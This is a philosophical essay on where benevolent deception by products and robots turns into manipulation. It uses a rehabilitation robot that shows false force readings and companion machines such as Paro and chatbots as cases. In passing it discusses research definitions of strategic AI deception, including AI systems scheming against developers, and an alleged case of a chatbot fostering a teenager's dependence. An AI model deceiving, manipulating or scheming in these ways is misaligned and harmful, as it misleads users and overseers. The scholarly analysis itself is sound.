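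## Where benevolent deception ends and manipulation begins

If all deception is manipulation, there is no boundary between the two. Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville take this view, describing deception as covert manipulation. Radim Bělohrad argues the reverse, that all manipulation is deceptive, because manipulators always hide what they are doing. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, rejects both views and argues that deception and manipulation only partly overlap.

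### Four combinations

In many of Cohen's cases of manipulation without deception, everyone can see what is happening. In one, two parents are discussing whether to go camping, and the one who wants to go asks the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The other parent understands the tactic but gives in. Bělohrad would reply that an open influence too strong to resist is coercion. Cohen answers with the example of the attractive sales representatives whom drug companies send to doctors. The doctors know why the companies chose them, and the visits still work, but it would be absurd to say that the representatives coerce anyone.

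Cohen gives an example of deception without manipulation. Smith is waiting at a crossing in a foul mood when a passer-by asks whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. In Cohen's view, a manipulator has to understand how the other person's mind works and make use of it, whereas Smith gives a false answer without thinking about the passer-by. Cohen admits that the example is not decisive, since there is no agreed definition of manipulation to test it against. A defender of the trickery account could say that Smith did manipulate the passer-by, though only slightly.

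Products can be found for all four combinations:

| | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Deceptive** | A checkout offer that looks like a discount from the shop but enrols the customer in another company's paid club | A telephone exchange that connects a wrong number and lets the caller think she misdialled |
| **Not deceptive** | A health app that tells a user to be ashamed of her meal | A rehabilitation robot that shows the true force and offers encouragement |

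*How Deceptive Is Your Persuasive Design?*, by the design consultant Chris Nodder, describes the checkout offer. The clubs attract people with something free, put the legal wording where few will read it and make the monthly fee hard to cancel. The telephone exchange is less clear-cut. The caller redials, as she would have after an error message, so her false belief that she misdialed hardly changes what she does. But the engineers benefited from people's readiness to blame themselves.

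How we classify a product also depends on how broadly we define deception. Cohen imagines a company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe, wrongly, that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen calls this manipulation without deception, because the company asserts nothing by choosing a colour. If deception means causing a false belief, the company both manipulates and deceives its customers.

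Some AI researchers avoid these questions by defining deception as a special case of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues do this, and so does *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of persuasion by language models. The survey defines manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how people decide, and deception as manipulation through false beliefs. These definitions are convenient for sorting experiments, but they fit badly when a model simply gets something wrong. The survey includes such errors as "non-strategic deception", but acknowledges that "misleading output" might be a better name.

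If manipulation always does some harm, the definition also implies that every benevolent deception involves a wrong that its benefits must make up for. That may be true, but it needs an argument, since it does not follow from the fact that somebody holds a false belief. The definition also obscures a practical difference. A false reading can be corrected by giving the user the true one, but no correction helps a user whose app is shaming her.

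The rehabilitation robot that under-reports force is probably both deceptive and manipulative. Its reading is false, like Smith's answer, but the designers chose it because they knew that patients work towards the number on the screen. This counts as manipulation on most accounts, though not on the pressure account. So a deception can be both benevolent and manipulative. The rules people propose for telling good deceptions from bad ones are meant to separate deceptions that help the user from those that merely use her, rather than to define manipulation, although merely using someone is what people usually mean when they complain of manipulation. Below, a rule "passes" a product if it classes the product's deception as benevolent.

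### One robot in four versions

Suppose a patient rents a rehabilitation robot for a monthly fee. She pushes with a force of 20 newtons and the screen shows 18. To see 20 on the screen, she has to push with about 22. The company might have any of four arrangements:

- **Agreed:** the patient has accepted in advance that some readings will be too low, without knowing which.
- **Unannounced:** the company lowers the readings to speed her recovery, and has not told her.
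- **Renewal:** she has recovered almost fully, and the company lowers the readings so that she will think she still needs the robot.
- **Mixed:** she still has progress to make, and the company lowers the readings both to make her push harder and to make her renew.

The screen looks the same in all four versions, so a rule that separates them has to consider more than whether the reading is true. Any low reading makes progress seem slower, so a company that rents out robots may gain renewals from it even if nobody planned that. The unannounced version becomes the mixed version once the staff notice the extra income and come to rely on it.

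### Who benefits

The simplest rule is that a product may deceive people only for their own good. In *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, Shim and Arkin (2016) borrow the psychologist Bella DePaulo's distinction between self-oriented deception, which is meant to benefit the deceiver, and other-oriented deception, which is meant to benefit the person deceived. They think social robots should practise only the other-oriented kind.

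The distinction is part of their larger taxonomy, which Esposito, Rossi and Rossi summarise in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*. The taxonomy classifies a deception by its target (human or non-human), its goal (self-oriented or other-oriented) and its method (physical, through the robot's body, or behavioural), which gives eight types. The rehabilitation robot deceives a human through its behaviour, for her own benefit. Shim gives military deception as an example of self-oriented deception.

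The rule can both label harmless lies as manipulation and miss real manipulation. Smith's lie benefits only Smith but, according to Cohen, does not manipulate anyone. The health app's shame message might benefit only the user and still be manipulative. The rule also doesn't cover cases where both sides gain, which are normal for commercial products and are included in Adar and colleagues' definition of benevolent deception.

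When a deceptive design benefits both the designer and others, Nodder's test is to compare the benefits. The design is acceptable if users or society gain at least as much as the designer does. This comparison places designs on a scale from evil through commercial and motivational to charitable. Amazon's notice that only nine copies of a book remain suggests that the book is scarce, but Amazon just keeps little stock and reorders often. Nodder thinks this does customers little harm, whereas the discount clubs take a lot of money for something that many members never wanted.

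The comparison goes wrong in the mixed version. Suppose the low readings let the patient regain the use of her hand a year early, but also lead her to pay for six months of useless training. Her gain is far larger than the company's, so the design passes, even though the company could have helped her hand without charging her for those six months. The test misses this loss because it compares only total benefits. Because it also counts benefits to society, it might even pass a charity's website that tricked visitors into monthly donations. Nodder expects the test to have flaws and says several counterexamples come to mind.

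### What end the deception serves

Isaac and Bridewell, whose account of conversational norms Danaher builds on, hold that deception is acceptable when its ulterior purpose serves a greater good. They count helping a robot fit smoothly into social life as one such good.

Bridewell and Isaac also have a practical reason for caring about motive. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, they note that when nobody has an ulterior motive, clarification or education should be enough to resolve an apparent disagreement. If the robot shows 18 because of a faulty sensor, an engineer can fix the problem by recalibrating it. If the company wants the patient to keep renting, correcting the sensor will not remove the company's reason to mislead her. It could turn to *paltering*, which means distracting someone with an irrelevant truth, and list every exercise she still finds difficult without mentioning that she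 has met her goal. A rule about motive covers that list, which a rule against false readings would miss.

The weakness is that the "greater good" need not include the good of the person deceived. Danaher's example of justified deception is someone who lies to the Nazi authorities to protect Jews hiding in the basement. The lie is admirable, but it is not meant to benefit the authorities, and a case about deceiving persecutors is a poor guide to dealing with customers.

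*(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, describes a less extreme case. Two teammates are searching a building after an earthquake, and one needs to get through a locked door but has no key. That teammate blocks the other's route so that the other has to open the door. The team does better, but the misled teammate takes a longer path without knowing why. In the study, three groups of about 50 people gave their views on this and similar tricks. Overall, opinions clustered for and against, and people were more comfortable when the misled teammate was a robot.

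A clinic with a long waiting list could likewise use a rehabilitation robot to overstate a patient's progress so that she goes home early and frees a place. The end might be good overall, but the deception would not be benevolent towards her. Among the four versions, the agreed and unannounced robots pass the rule and the renewal robot fails it. Danaher's Cyrano question is whose motives the robot serves. In the mixed version, the same false reading serves both the patient's and the company's, so the answer doesn't tell us what to do.

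### What the designer intended

Judging a design instead by whether the designer meant to help the user would excuse honest accidents, but it would also excuse manipulation done out of kindness. In another of Cohen's cases, Nicole needs a shelf and could easily buy one, but she asks a neighbour to make it because he used to take pride in his carpentry and has felt worthless since a stroke. She plays on his vanity and his fondness for her, entirely for his sake.

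Cohen thinks that Nicole manipulates her neighbour without deceiving him, even though he wrongly believes that she came for help. She really does need a shelf, and neighbours do not have to explain their motives to each other. Cohen follows Thomas Carson in holding that withholding information is deceptive if there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. The robot's makers can't use this defence, because people expect a measuring device to report what it measured, and a clinic has a duty to its patients.

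In the mixed version, the company can truthfully say that it meant to help. We could test how much that intention mattered by asking what the company would have done if its two aims had conflicted. It put the patient first if it would have kept the low readings even if they sped recovery but reduced renewals, and would have dropped them if they increased renewals but did nothing for recovery. This resembles Klenk's test of whether designers would have chosen a feature for other reasons, and it makes the intention rule usable in mixed cases. But applying it requires access to the company's internal records, and if automated testing selected the readings, those records may not contain a decision.

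### The effect on beliefs and choices

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) proposes defining deception and manipulation without reference to intention. A language model can invent a slander about a real person without anyone intending to deceive, and a political campaign could send thousands of AI-written messages without its staff knowing that some are misleading. Even if AI systems have beliefs and intentions, they are very hard to identify, and a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. According to Esposito and colleagues, the robot ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra similarly thinks that the ethics of robot deception should focus on the deceived rather than the deceiver.

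Tarsney also wants stricter standards for AI than for people. We tolerate a lawyer who professes more confidence in a client than she feels, partly because we know how to discount what she says. People may not know how to do the same with a machine they trust completely. Tarsney relies so heavily on navigation apps, for example, that an app could easily send him past particular billboards or restaurants.

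Tarsney calls a statement *deceptive* about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. It is *manipulative* about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. Conditions are semi-ideal when she has been shown all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think, given how difficult the question is. She need not reason well or even take in everything she sees. Tarsney keeps the standard this low so that researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions and find out what they think.

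We can express beliefs about a yes-or-no question as probabilities. Suppose the patient thinks there is a 60 percent chance she has recovered enough to stop renting the robot. With her full records and time to study them, she would say 70 percent. A low reading that brings her down to 40 percent is deceptive because it moves her further from 70. A flattering reading that takes her up to 95 percent is also deceptive, because it moves her from 10 points away to 25. A reading that takes her to 75 percent is not deceptive, even though it overshoots, because it leaves her only 5 points away. Choices have no such scale, so Tarsney uses a ranking. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose an option that she would, on informed reflection, rank below the one she would otherwise have chosen.

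The standard is the person's own considered view, not the truth or her welfare. Tarsney rejects those alternatives because they would permit paternalism. Under them, an AI system could hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to promote the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise. In practice, developers and regulators would be promoting their own beliefs and values. Tarsney adds that when a judgement about what is good for people is uncontroversial, paternalism is generally unnecessary. The rehabilitation robot is an awkward case for that claim, because the patient and her therapist agree completely on the goal, but habit and a lack of confidence stand in her way.

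Tarsney wrote about systems that generate language, but the definitions also apply to a number on a screen. The false reading deceives the patient about how hard she pushed. Making her push harder is not manipulative if she would want to do so after seeing all the facts, but making her renew is manipulative if she would then want to stop paying. The mixed robot therefore manipulates her about the renewal but not about the exercise. This rule gives a clearer answer than the others discussed so far because it judges each choice separately instead of the product as a whole.

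The account still has gaps. Tarsney uses "available" to mean available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet, but the patient's true readings are on the company's server. On a strict reading of the definition, she would lack the one fact that the robot misstates, even in semi-ideal conditions. The obvious fix is to count the company's records as available.

A more basic objection is that the account ignores the method of influence. Tarsney accepts that an AI system could use people's intuitions and mental shortcuts to lead them to choices they would endorse, without calling this manipulation. On this account, the health app's shame message would not be manipulative if the user, on reflection, wanted to eat differently. Philosophers who think manipulation is wrong because it treats reasons merely as tools for changing behavior would disagree.

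Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that such definitions include simple and fairly harmless cases, and give researchers little help in deciding which internal mechanisms to look for. Berger's own definition requires the system to have states that function like beliefs and desires. The system must treat a claim as false, want someone to believe it, and expect its behaviour to bring that about. Berger would ascribe very limited states of this kind even to a thermostat. But a robot that subtracts two newtons by a fixed rule has no state that concerns the patient's beliefs, so it would not strategically deceive her. A chatbot coach might do so if it kept track of what she thought of her progress. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, requires only the ability to produce false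 beliefs in others to achieve one's own goals.

These definitions suit someone looking for AI systems that might scheme against their developers. Tarsney's definition suits products better, because the patient has the same complaint about a false reading whether or not the robot has anything like a desire.

### Whether the user is harmed

Another rule judges deception only by whether it leaves the user worse off. Akbulut and colleagues call this outcome harm, which occurs if the influence succeeds and the resulting change goes against the person's interests. The unannounced robot passes this test if the patient recovers well, but not if she strains a healing tendon because she is pushing harder than she knows. That is a real danger when the misleading device is also her only gauge of effort. Such an injury would make the design reckless but not necessarily manipulative.

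The renewal version is the opposite kind of counterexample. Suppose the extra months give the patient a small benefit, worth about what she pays for them. She is no worse off, but the company has still tricked her into buying something. In the mixed version, applying the harm rule means weighing her recovery against her fees, which raises the same problem as Nodder's comparison.

### Whether the user would endorse it

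Perhaps the test is whether the user would approve of the deception if she learned of it. Nodder allows deception when people have given "implicit consent", as the audience does at a magic show. The audience knows there will be tricks but not how they work, and the patient in the agreed version is in a similar position. If the company told her that the robot always subtracts 10 percent, she could correct for it, and the reading would no longer deceive her.

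The technique might no longer work after she had agreed to it. Cohen cites growing evidence that placebos can help patients who know they are taking them. That is encouraging, but the technique, unlike a placebo pill, depends on the patient misreading a measurement.

Consent also has to cover the specific deception and its possible effects. Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask what a patient is consenting to if her doctor withholds part of the truth. They cite *Chester v Afshar* (2004), in which a British court held a surgeon liable for failing to mention a 1 to 2 percent risk of paralysis. By that standard, a line about "motivational feedback" in the terms of service would not be enough. The patient would need to know that the robot may give false readings and that these could affect her decision to renew.

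If the patient has not agreed beforehand, somebody has to predict whether she would. General surveys are not much help. When Shim and Arkin asked 34 older adults whether a robot may misrepresent information if it can help humans, the average answer was 3.24 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to undecided. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) reports that people accepted a robot's lie about the outside world to spare someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own capabilities. The patient's strength is a fact about the outside world, which counts slightly in the robot's favour. The company could do better by asking former patients. It would have to include those who made no progress, because a patient who recovered may approve of the trick only because it worked.

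Endorsement can also be misleading, because a product may create the approval that is supposed to justify it. A lonely person who spends a year with a companion chatbot, for example, may come to approve of everything that kept her using it. People can also endorse manipulation. A smoker might ask an app to nag and shame him whenever he buys cigarettes. His request may make the shaming acceptable, but it is still manipulation because it pressures him without giving him reasons to quit.

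In the mixed version, we get a better result if we ask the patient separately about each use of the low readings. She would probably approve of them during training and object to them when her subscription comes up for renewal. If we asked only whether she approved of the robot, her gratitude for the use of her hand might hide that objection.

### Whether it targets a belief or a decision

Cohen suggests that deception interferes with the content of someone's judgement, by supplying false information, while manipulation interferes with how the judgement works. People who design a false reading usually want someone to act on it, so a rule that let products mislead people about facts but not steer their decisions would forbid nearly every deceptive design, including all four robots.

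The rule also misses manipulation that isn't aimed at any decision. Cohen mentions a man who manipulates a woman's emotions so that she will like him, and many companion chatbots could do the same. It is better to ask, as Tarsney's account suggests, which decisions the false belief will affect and whether it moves each of them towards or away from what the user would endorse.

### Whether the user can switch it off

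An off switch returns control to the user only if she knows what the switch does. If the unannounced robot had a button marked "show true readings", the patient would realise that the usual readings were false, and the company would have to seek her agreement. She would learn nothing from a button marked "motivation mode". A switch also does not make an open influence harmless. If an app sends guilt-inducing notifications that the user can turn off, they are still manipulative until she does.

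A related safeguard allows a product to mislead users but requires it to answer honestly when asked. Tarsney discusses a 2021 proposal by Evans and colleagues to let users ask an AI system whether an impartial auditor would judge its last statement misleading. Tarsney thinks this is useful but insufficient, because unwary users may not ask, and a capable system could gain so much trust that users see no need to.

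The company could have the mixed robot show the patient her true readings for the whole month before each renewal, without waiting for her to ask. She would still have pushed harder during training, and she would decide about her subscription with accurate information. The drawback is that she would learn the daily readings were false and might stop trusting them. But a company that refused to tell her the truth even at the end of treatment would have trouble explaining how its secrecy helped her recover.

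### A combined test

The table shows the result of applying each rule to the four robots, assuming that the patient wants to recover and that the low readings do not injure her.

| Rule | Agreed | Unannounced | Renewal | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Pass | Pass | Fail | No answer; a pass on Nodder's version if she gains at least as much as the company |
| Ulterior end | Pass | Pass | Fail | No answer |
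| Designer's intention | Pass | Pass | Fail | Depends on which aim would have won in a conflict |
| Harm | Pass | Pass | Fail, unless the extra months are worth the fee | Depends on the balance of gains and losses |
| Endorsement | Pass | Probably pass | Fail | Pass for the exercise, fail for the renewal |
| Belief or decision | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Tarsney's test of each choice | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass for the exercise, fail for the renewal |
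| Off switch | Pass, if she has one | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Endorsement and Tarsney's test handle the mixed case best, provided that we apply them to one decision at a time. They need some help from the other rules. The literature does not contain a single agreed test, but its better ideas fit together. A deceptive product stays on the benevolent side if it meets four conditions:

- It serves a goal that the user already has, and not only somebody else's idea of the greater good.
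- It moves every decision that the false belief is likely to affect towards what she would choose with time to think and all the relevant information, including the company's own records.
- She has agreed to the practice or, if asking her would defeat it, most people in her position approve when they learn of it, including those whom it did not help.
- The company would keep the deception even if it earned nothing from it.

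The renewal robot fails all four conditions. The mixed robot fails because of the renewal decision, but showing the patient the true readings before she pays would fix this. The unannounced robot passes only if the company has actually asked former patients and the low readings are not increasing subscription sales. The agreed robot passes most easily, but it may be the least effective.

The test does not settle what to do about people who cannot consider the matter. A resident with advanced dementia who waits at the fake bus stop outside her nursing home would not be in semi-ideal conditions even with unlimited information and time. Nodder relies on the consent of relatives and on the guess that residents would have agreed before they became ill. Both are reasonable substitutes for the resident's own endorsement.

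The companion chatbot raises a different problem because it may change what its user wants. At first, she might say she would never want software to keep her up at night by telling her it will miss her. A year later, she might say it is the best part of her day. The test depends on what she would endorse, but it gives no rule for choosing between these answers.

A company also has to choose one design for many people. If opinion on helpful deception is as divided as Chakraborti and Kambhampati found, a robot that lowers everyone's readings will deceive some patients who would have refused. Asking each patient first would solve this but make the technique somewhat less effective. Even a patient who would have agreed may reasonably feel that the company should have asked her.

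## Machines that appear to feel or care

Paro, the robot seal used in care homes, is advertised as therapeutic for people who are old, ill or emotionally troubled. It can tell gentle stroking from rough handling, and it appears to make eye contact by turning towards a voice. *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007) describes Ruth, a 72-year-old nursing home resident whose son had broken off contact with her. Ruth came to think that Paro was as depressed as she was. She stroked it and said, "Yes, you're sad, aren't you," and she comforted herself by comforting the robot.

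Ruth presumably did not think Paro was a live seal. The dispute is about whether she believed it was sad, and whether its makers did anything wrong if they encouraged that belief. Danaher's term "superficial state deception" applies only if Paro does not feel sadness, and several of the arguments about Paro depend on the same assumption.

### A duty to see the world as it is

Sparrow's *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) made the best-known case against such products. His example was Aibo, a Sony robot dog whose publicity promised "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". A real dog has experiences its owner can share, and it can return her affection. Sparrow argues that a robot only imitates this. To love the robot as she would love a dog, its owner has to believe that it loves her back. If she says she knows it is a machine and loves it anyway, Sparrow concludes that she must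 hold the mistaken belief subconsciously. He argues that we have a weak duty to ourselves to see the world accurately, and that she breaks it by giving time and energy to a worthless relationship.

Sparrow criticizes designers more than owners. He admits that it may be "over-dramatic" to call the owner's happiness unethical, but he thinks a company does wrong if it intends people to become attached to a robot through false beliefs, and may do wrong if it merely foresees this. He compares robot pets to a virtual reality device that convinces bedridden grandparents they are going skiing and attending dances. They might be delighted, and might choose to stay in the simulation after learning the truth, but few people would accept it as a solution to their isolation. The comparison is less convincing for Paro, because a resident can hold the robot for half an hour and still have lunch with her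 friends.

The duty is also hard to apply to people with severe dementia, because they cannot have a duty to see accurately what they are no longer able to see. The designers might still wrong them, but Sparrow would need another reason for saying so.

Other critics reject the claim that love for a robot requires a false belief. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* compares it to the emotions people feel for characters and events they know are imaginary. The book *Social Robots* proposes a similar model, "fictional dualism", in which users overlay the machine with a fictional character that has wants and needs. On this view, Ruth could pity Paro as a reader pities someone in a novel, without anyone having deceived her. The comparison works best for people who can recognize that the character is fictional. Some residents with dementia can't, so the staff may be the only ones who understand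 it as fiction.

### Whether the robot's side matters

Turkle, who has studied people's relations with computers at MIT since the 1970s, is often quoted as saying that "simulated feeling is not feeling, and simulated love is never love." In the 2007 paper she used these words to sum up what people thought in the early days of AI, and observed that this distinction had since eroded. Danaher quotes a later version as Turkle's own view. Turkle argues that a relationship depends on what both parties feel, and that with a robot the person supplies the feelings on both sides. Robots encourage this with behavior such as eye contact, which presses what she calls "Darwinian buttons" and leads people to respond as if they were in a relationship.

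Two men in Turkle's paper wanted different things from a companion. Jonathan, aged 74, wished his robot doll were smarter so that he could tell it his problems, because it wouldn't criticise him. Richard, a former colleague of Turkle's who was severely disabled after a car accident, recalled a carer who dragged him by his tubes. He said a robot would never do that, but he still preferred the carer because she had a story and he could find out about it. Turkle also found that most nursing home residents, given the choice, would rather talk to one of her researchers than spend time with a robot.

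Turkle extended the argument to chatbots in a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023). She said that online life had accustomed people to companionship "without the demands of friendship", and warned that AI companions could erode people's emotional capacities.

Even if simulated feeling is never feeling, the user is not necessarily deceived or worse off. The slogan is about the machine, and an objection to Paro has to show that Ruth, whose comfort was real, was deceived or left worse off. The slogan also may not hold for every future machine. Prescott suggests in *Robots are not just tools* that the distinction between real and artificial psychological capacities may turn out to be baseless, and Turkle leaves open whether robots might one day deserve the feelings they evoke.

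### Judging the illusion by its harms

Sharkey and Sharkey think that Paro can deceive people whatever its makers intended. They accept that there is evidence that robot pets improve the wellbeing of vulnerable people, and their argument does not require a relationship with Paro to be worthless. They ask what harm the illusion is likely to do, and they divide the risks into two groups.

One risk of machines that appear to feel or care is misplaced attachment. Babies left with robots for long periods might not form secure attachments to people, and children with an endlessly agreeable robot friend might miss out on the give and take of friendship with other children. Older people might neglect their friends, worry about the robot, or confide in it without knowing who else will learn what they said. Their relatives might visit less often because they think the robot provides enough company.

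People may overestimate the competence of a robot that seems to understand them and give it work that it cannot do. A robot looking after children, for example, would have to distinguish a child who picks up scissors for a craft project from one who is about to poke them into a toaster. An older person might also follow bad advice from a robot she regards as a friend.

Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that much of this is speculative. They rely on indirect evidence, such as studies of Romanian orphanages, because no ethics committee would let researchers leave babies with robots. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) tested a milder case with 14 people aged 61 to 90 in two retirement villages. Participants had eight sessions with a teaching robot over four weeks, and most met it both with and without displays of emotion. The displays did not seem to affect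 how attached they became, and attachment stayed low to medium. This is mildly reassuring, but the group was small and the researchers deliberately kept the emotional deception slight. They also excluded data from two people with low scores on a cognitive test, who were closer to the residents Sharkey and Sharkey worry about most.

Judging by harm also means that the same robot can be acceptable in one care home and harmful in another. Turkle notes that many families find it easier to leave a parent playing with a robot than staring at a wall. Any deception involved is probably benevolent if Paro fills an hour when nobody would have come, but if a daughter stops visiting because her mother has Paro, the mother loses something the robot can't replace. *In the Hands of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) predicts that economic pressure on the care sector would make this loss common.

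Sharkey and Sharkey propose that manufacturers of robots for sensitive uses should have to produce evidence of safety before selling them, as drug companies do. Such evidence could show whether Paro upsets people, but would be less useful for predicting whether a particular care home will cut its staff.

### Whether there is a false belief at all

*Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* (Damiano and Dumouchel, 2018) defends building robots that prompt people to respond to them socially. As Danaher explains their argument, critics such as Turkle assume that an expression of emotion is honest only if a matching inner state lies behind it. Damiano and Dumouchel consider this view of the mind outdated. They see emotions as a way for two parties to coordinate their behaviour, so they judge a cue true or false by how well it helps them coordinate. They add that people react to such cues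 immediately, without first working out what the other party feels, so the reaction doesn't depend on a false belief. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* (Airenti, 2018) supports the last point, arguing that adults sometimes treat objects as if they had minds while knowing that they don't.

A cue can produce a false belief even when it doesn't require one. In one of Turkle's studies, 30 schoolchildren took home a Furby, a toy designed to speak its own language at first and more English over time. Most became convinced they had taught it English, and a five-year-old was confident it loved her back. It also seems wrong to measure the truth of a cue by how well it coordinates behaviour, since a swindler's warmth can coordinate behaviour very well.

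Danaher reaches a similar conclusion without making truth depend on usefulness. His theory, *ethical behaviourism*, concerns the evidence for others' feelings. A woman knows her own feelings directly, but her partner has only her behaviour to go on. If a robot consistently behaved in every way as though it cared about someone, that person would be entitled to treat its care as genuine. Danaher argues that facts about biology or brains should not override such evidence. Some people have much less brain tissue than usual but behave normally, and nobody thinks their feelings are fake. He claims only that a cue isn't deceptive merely because it comes from a robot, not that feelings are nothing more than behaviour.

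The theory requires behaviour to be complete and consistent. Painted eyes are no evidence that a robot can see, so an observer should check whether its gaze follows her and whether it can describe her clothes. If a robot shows affection but does few of the other things that friends do, Danaher calls its affection incomplete rather than false. If it also acts against its user's interests, it is inconsistent and may be a false friend. Paro's affection is incomplete because its responses to touch and sound give Ruth no reason to think that it understands what her son did. A companion chatbot that professes love while keeping its user up late is worse because it is inconsistent.

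One objection is that behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling when it has been designed. A whimper is better evidence of pain in a dog than in a product whose makers added it because customers find it touching. In *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, Sætra (2021) objects instead that people inevitably infer hidden states from surface ones, so a robot that fakes empathy also conceals its lack of empathy. Similarly, a robot that holds its chin and appears to ponder a question conceals that it could have answered at once. Sætra concludes that superficial state deception is real deception and can be a betrayal, whereas Danaher says this only of hidden state deception. Danaher could reply that the empathy example assumes the robot has no empathy, which is the point in dispute. He could not say this about the pause, because the engineers know how quickly the robot can answer.

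Sætra also distinguishes two effects on the user. In *full deception*, the user believes, consciously and subconsciously, that the machine is a person, an animal or something else it is not. In *partial deception*, the user knows what the machine is but can't help reacting as if it were alive. Sætra compares partial deception with the finding that people behave better near a poster of a pair of eyes. Ruth's case looks like partial deception.

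The poster shows why the second category is controversial. Nobody who drops less litter in front of it believes that the poster can see. If deception means causing a false belief, partial deception counts only if the automatic reaction is itself a kind of belief. Sparrow's argument depends on the reaction being a belief, which Airenti denies. How people act when they have something to lose by being wrong is probably better evidence of what they believe than how they talk. A resident who chats to Paro may be playing, but one who turns down an outing so that Paro won't be lonely probably believes, falsely, that it can feel lonely.

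Regardless of that classification, Sætra mainly worries that if machines keep giving unsupported signals of care, people may learn to discount such signals, even from one another. He presents this as a risk that researchers still need to investigate.

### Four levels of human likeness

These disagreements leave a designer with little practical guidance. Babel and colleagues offer some in a draft framework from April 2026 that grades products by what they claim about themselves. It uses three factors, each of which builds on the one before:

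- *humanlikeness*, meaning features that resemble a human enough to make people respond to the machine as one;
- *agency*, meaning independent action towards a goal;
- *selfhood*, meaning a lasting identity with mental states of its own, such as emotions.

| Level | What the machine claims | Example | Justification required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | None of the three | A delivery robot that does not speak | None |
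| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot but my calculations recommend..." | Little; this should be the standard for most products |
| 2: implicit | Humanlikeness and agency, without correction | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you! Keep going!" | A strong reason for not being explicit, such as better learning or health |
| 3: explicit | All three | "I will miss you if you die" | Absolute necessity, as in life-or-death situations |

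The levels depend on what the machine claims, not on what users read into it. A robot vacuum cleaner is at Level 0 even if its owner gives it a name. If it says "I love to vacuum!" it moves to Level 3, and a reminder that robots cannot really love things brings it back to Level 1. Paro, the robotic seal, is harder to place. It says nothing, but its apparent moods suggest emotions, which belong to selfhood. A strict reading would therefore put it at Level 3 and allow it only in emergencies.

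Babel and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether AI systems are sentient, but they also say that machines cannot at present have emotions, which is why they consider Level 3 a lie. The objection to claims that a machine has feelings doesn't depend on that premise, because a company with no good evidence that its chatbot misses anyone has no grounds for telling users that it does.

In the example of suicide intervention, a designer has as strong a reason as possible for a Level 3 claim, since it could save a life. But Babel and colleagues also want every user, or a guardian, to consent through a dialogue about the product's aims, methods and risks, and nobody can hold that dialogue with someone in a suicidal crisis. A crisis service could ask for consent when people sign up, but those who agreed would know that the machine might profess feelings to keep them alive, and a stranger who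 contacted it in an emergency would not have consented. One passage seems to relax the consent condition by also mentioning "a temporary solution while waiting for human assistance", which is the only option that fits such a stranger.

It is also hard to show that the deception is necessary. The machine could truthfully say that a counsellor is coming, or ask about the people who would miss the caller, and Babel and colleagues cite no evidence that honest replies like these work less well. A survivor who later learned that the sentence was scripted might conclude that nobody had cared. The claim is therefore easiest to defend for the few minutes before a human takes over.

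In their other, weaker Level 3 example, a machine tells a chemotherapy patient that it will be "very upset" if she does not take her medication. She usually has time to talk to a doctor, and the message pressures her without addressing any reasons she may have for refusing. Babel and colleagues also place the companion app Replika at Level 3, because it tells users that it loves and misses them. They call it debatable whether relief from loneliness justifies the risk of attachment and addiction, but it seems fairly clear that it does not by their own standard of absolute necessity.

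### The user's part in the illusion, and the limits of disclosure

Users often help create the impression that a machine cares. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, a program that turned people's statements into questions, much as some psychotherapists do. Students could easily see how it worked, but some still wanted to be alone with it. Turkle first thought they were pretending to talk to a person. She later thought they might simply have been happy to talk to a machine.

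Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, apply the media scholar Simone Natale's idea of *banal deception* to chatbots. Banal deception is part of how a technology ordinarily works, not a single identifiable trick. Typing dots and sympathetic phrases make a chatbot pleasant and easy to use, and also make it seem like a person. Users add to this impression with their own social expectations and respond as they would to a person, which keeps the conversation going. Because the effects build up slowly, Narwane and colleagues recommend that auditors study long interactions instead of screenshots.

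Narwane and colleagues' claim that users co-produce the deception could excuse companies too easily. They admit that it may sound harsh, and say that they want to help users take back control. They discuss *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT became his main companion and reinforced his dependence on it. A child in that position can't share responsibility for an illusion as an adult might, even if he contributes to it. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* calls anthropomorphism "aligned" when people see a mind in a machine because its humanlike features worked as intended, and "emergent" when they see one in a machine that nobody designed to look human. Someone who sees a mind in her vacuum cleaner supplies most of the illusion herself, but a company that adds typing dots and endearments to its product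 contributes to the illusion deliberately.

Telling people that they are dealing with a machine should prevent full deception, at least in those who understand and remember the message, but it does much less to prevent partial deception. In 2001 Turkle and her colleagues introduced 30 children aged 5 to 13 to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT with a broken arm. The children tried to comfort it. One of its developers then spent about half an hour showing each child how Cog tracked eyes and imitated movements, making it plain that the robot was following a list of instructions shown on a screen. Within minutes the children were again competing for its attention.

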